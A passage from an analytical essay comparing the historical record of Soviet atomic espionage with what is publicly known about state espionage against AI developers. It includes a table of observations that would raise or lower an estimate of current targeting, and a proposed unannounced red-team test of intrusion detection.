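Human agents need couriers and handlers, who can lead investigators from one spy to the next, as Harry Gold did. Decades later, officials who kept files on the spies could also defect or open an archive. A remote intruder may need none of these people on the victim's side. The intruder's traces are on the victim's computers, where a good investigator might find them within days. But if nobody looks, or the records are gone by the time someone does, there may be no courier who could confess. Remote thefts will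 therefore probably come to light either fairly soon or not at all, unless someone on the thief's side reveals them.

Attackers also have much less to find out before they begin. Soviet intelligence had to piece together from gossip and stray leads what the Americans were building and who was in charge. AI developers announce their models, sell access to them and name many of their senior staff, so a foreign service can learn without a spy that the work is valuable and where it takes place. No major intelligence service can have failed to notice the target, so ignorance of it cannot explain a lack of known cases. The starting estimate of how many governments are interested should therefore be higher.

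Public products make the results of theft harder to recognise, though. A rival that suddenly catches up might have stolen research, but it might also have copied outputs, hired experienced staff, read published papers or had the same idea. Zhang and others could trace the influence of stolen papers on the Soviet bomb because Igor Kurchatov's written assessments survive. Comparing two AI models from the outside doesn't provide that kind of evidence.

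The biggest difference from the record on Soviet atomic espionage is that the public has none of the attacker's files on AI espionage. Without the KGB's correspondence, historians would have little more than confessions and a defector's papers, and would not know what Moscow had asked for in 1942. Public knowledge of AI espionage is at roughly that stage. Some government may have better sources, but outsiders can't assume so.

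### What would change an estimate

Some kinds of news should move an estimate of current targeting a good deal, and others hardly at all.

| Observation | Effect on the estimate | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A defector or leaked file with written orders about AI developers | Large rise | It would show demand directly and might give a date |
| A trial that proves a foreign service directed an insider | Rise | It would put the first state case on the floor |
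| Several companies searching old records and finding thefts they had missed | Large rise | It would show that past coverage was low |
| Court evidence that Alfozan acted for private gain | Small fall | It would remove the strongest public hint of a state |
| A thorough search, of tested quality, that finds nothing | Fall | Silence means more when coverage is high |
| An attacker's plan that ranks AI below other targets | Fall | It would measure priority directly |
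| Another official or vendor warning without details | Almost none | Both would issue warnings in either case |
| Another friendly break-in | Almost none | It measures weakness, not hostile attempts |

AI developers could partly test their own ability to detect intrusions by hiring a team to attempt them without warning the security staff, then counting how many the staff notice. If the staff caught eight out of ten and found no hostile intrusions in the same year, two comparable attacks would have had only about a 4% chance of both going unnoticed. That figure would hold only for attackers no better than the hired team, and a foreign intelligence service might be much better. The test would still give outsiders a reason to prefer one row of the table of totals to another, provided that the company published the failures along with the successes.
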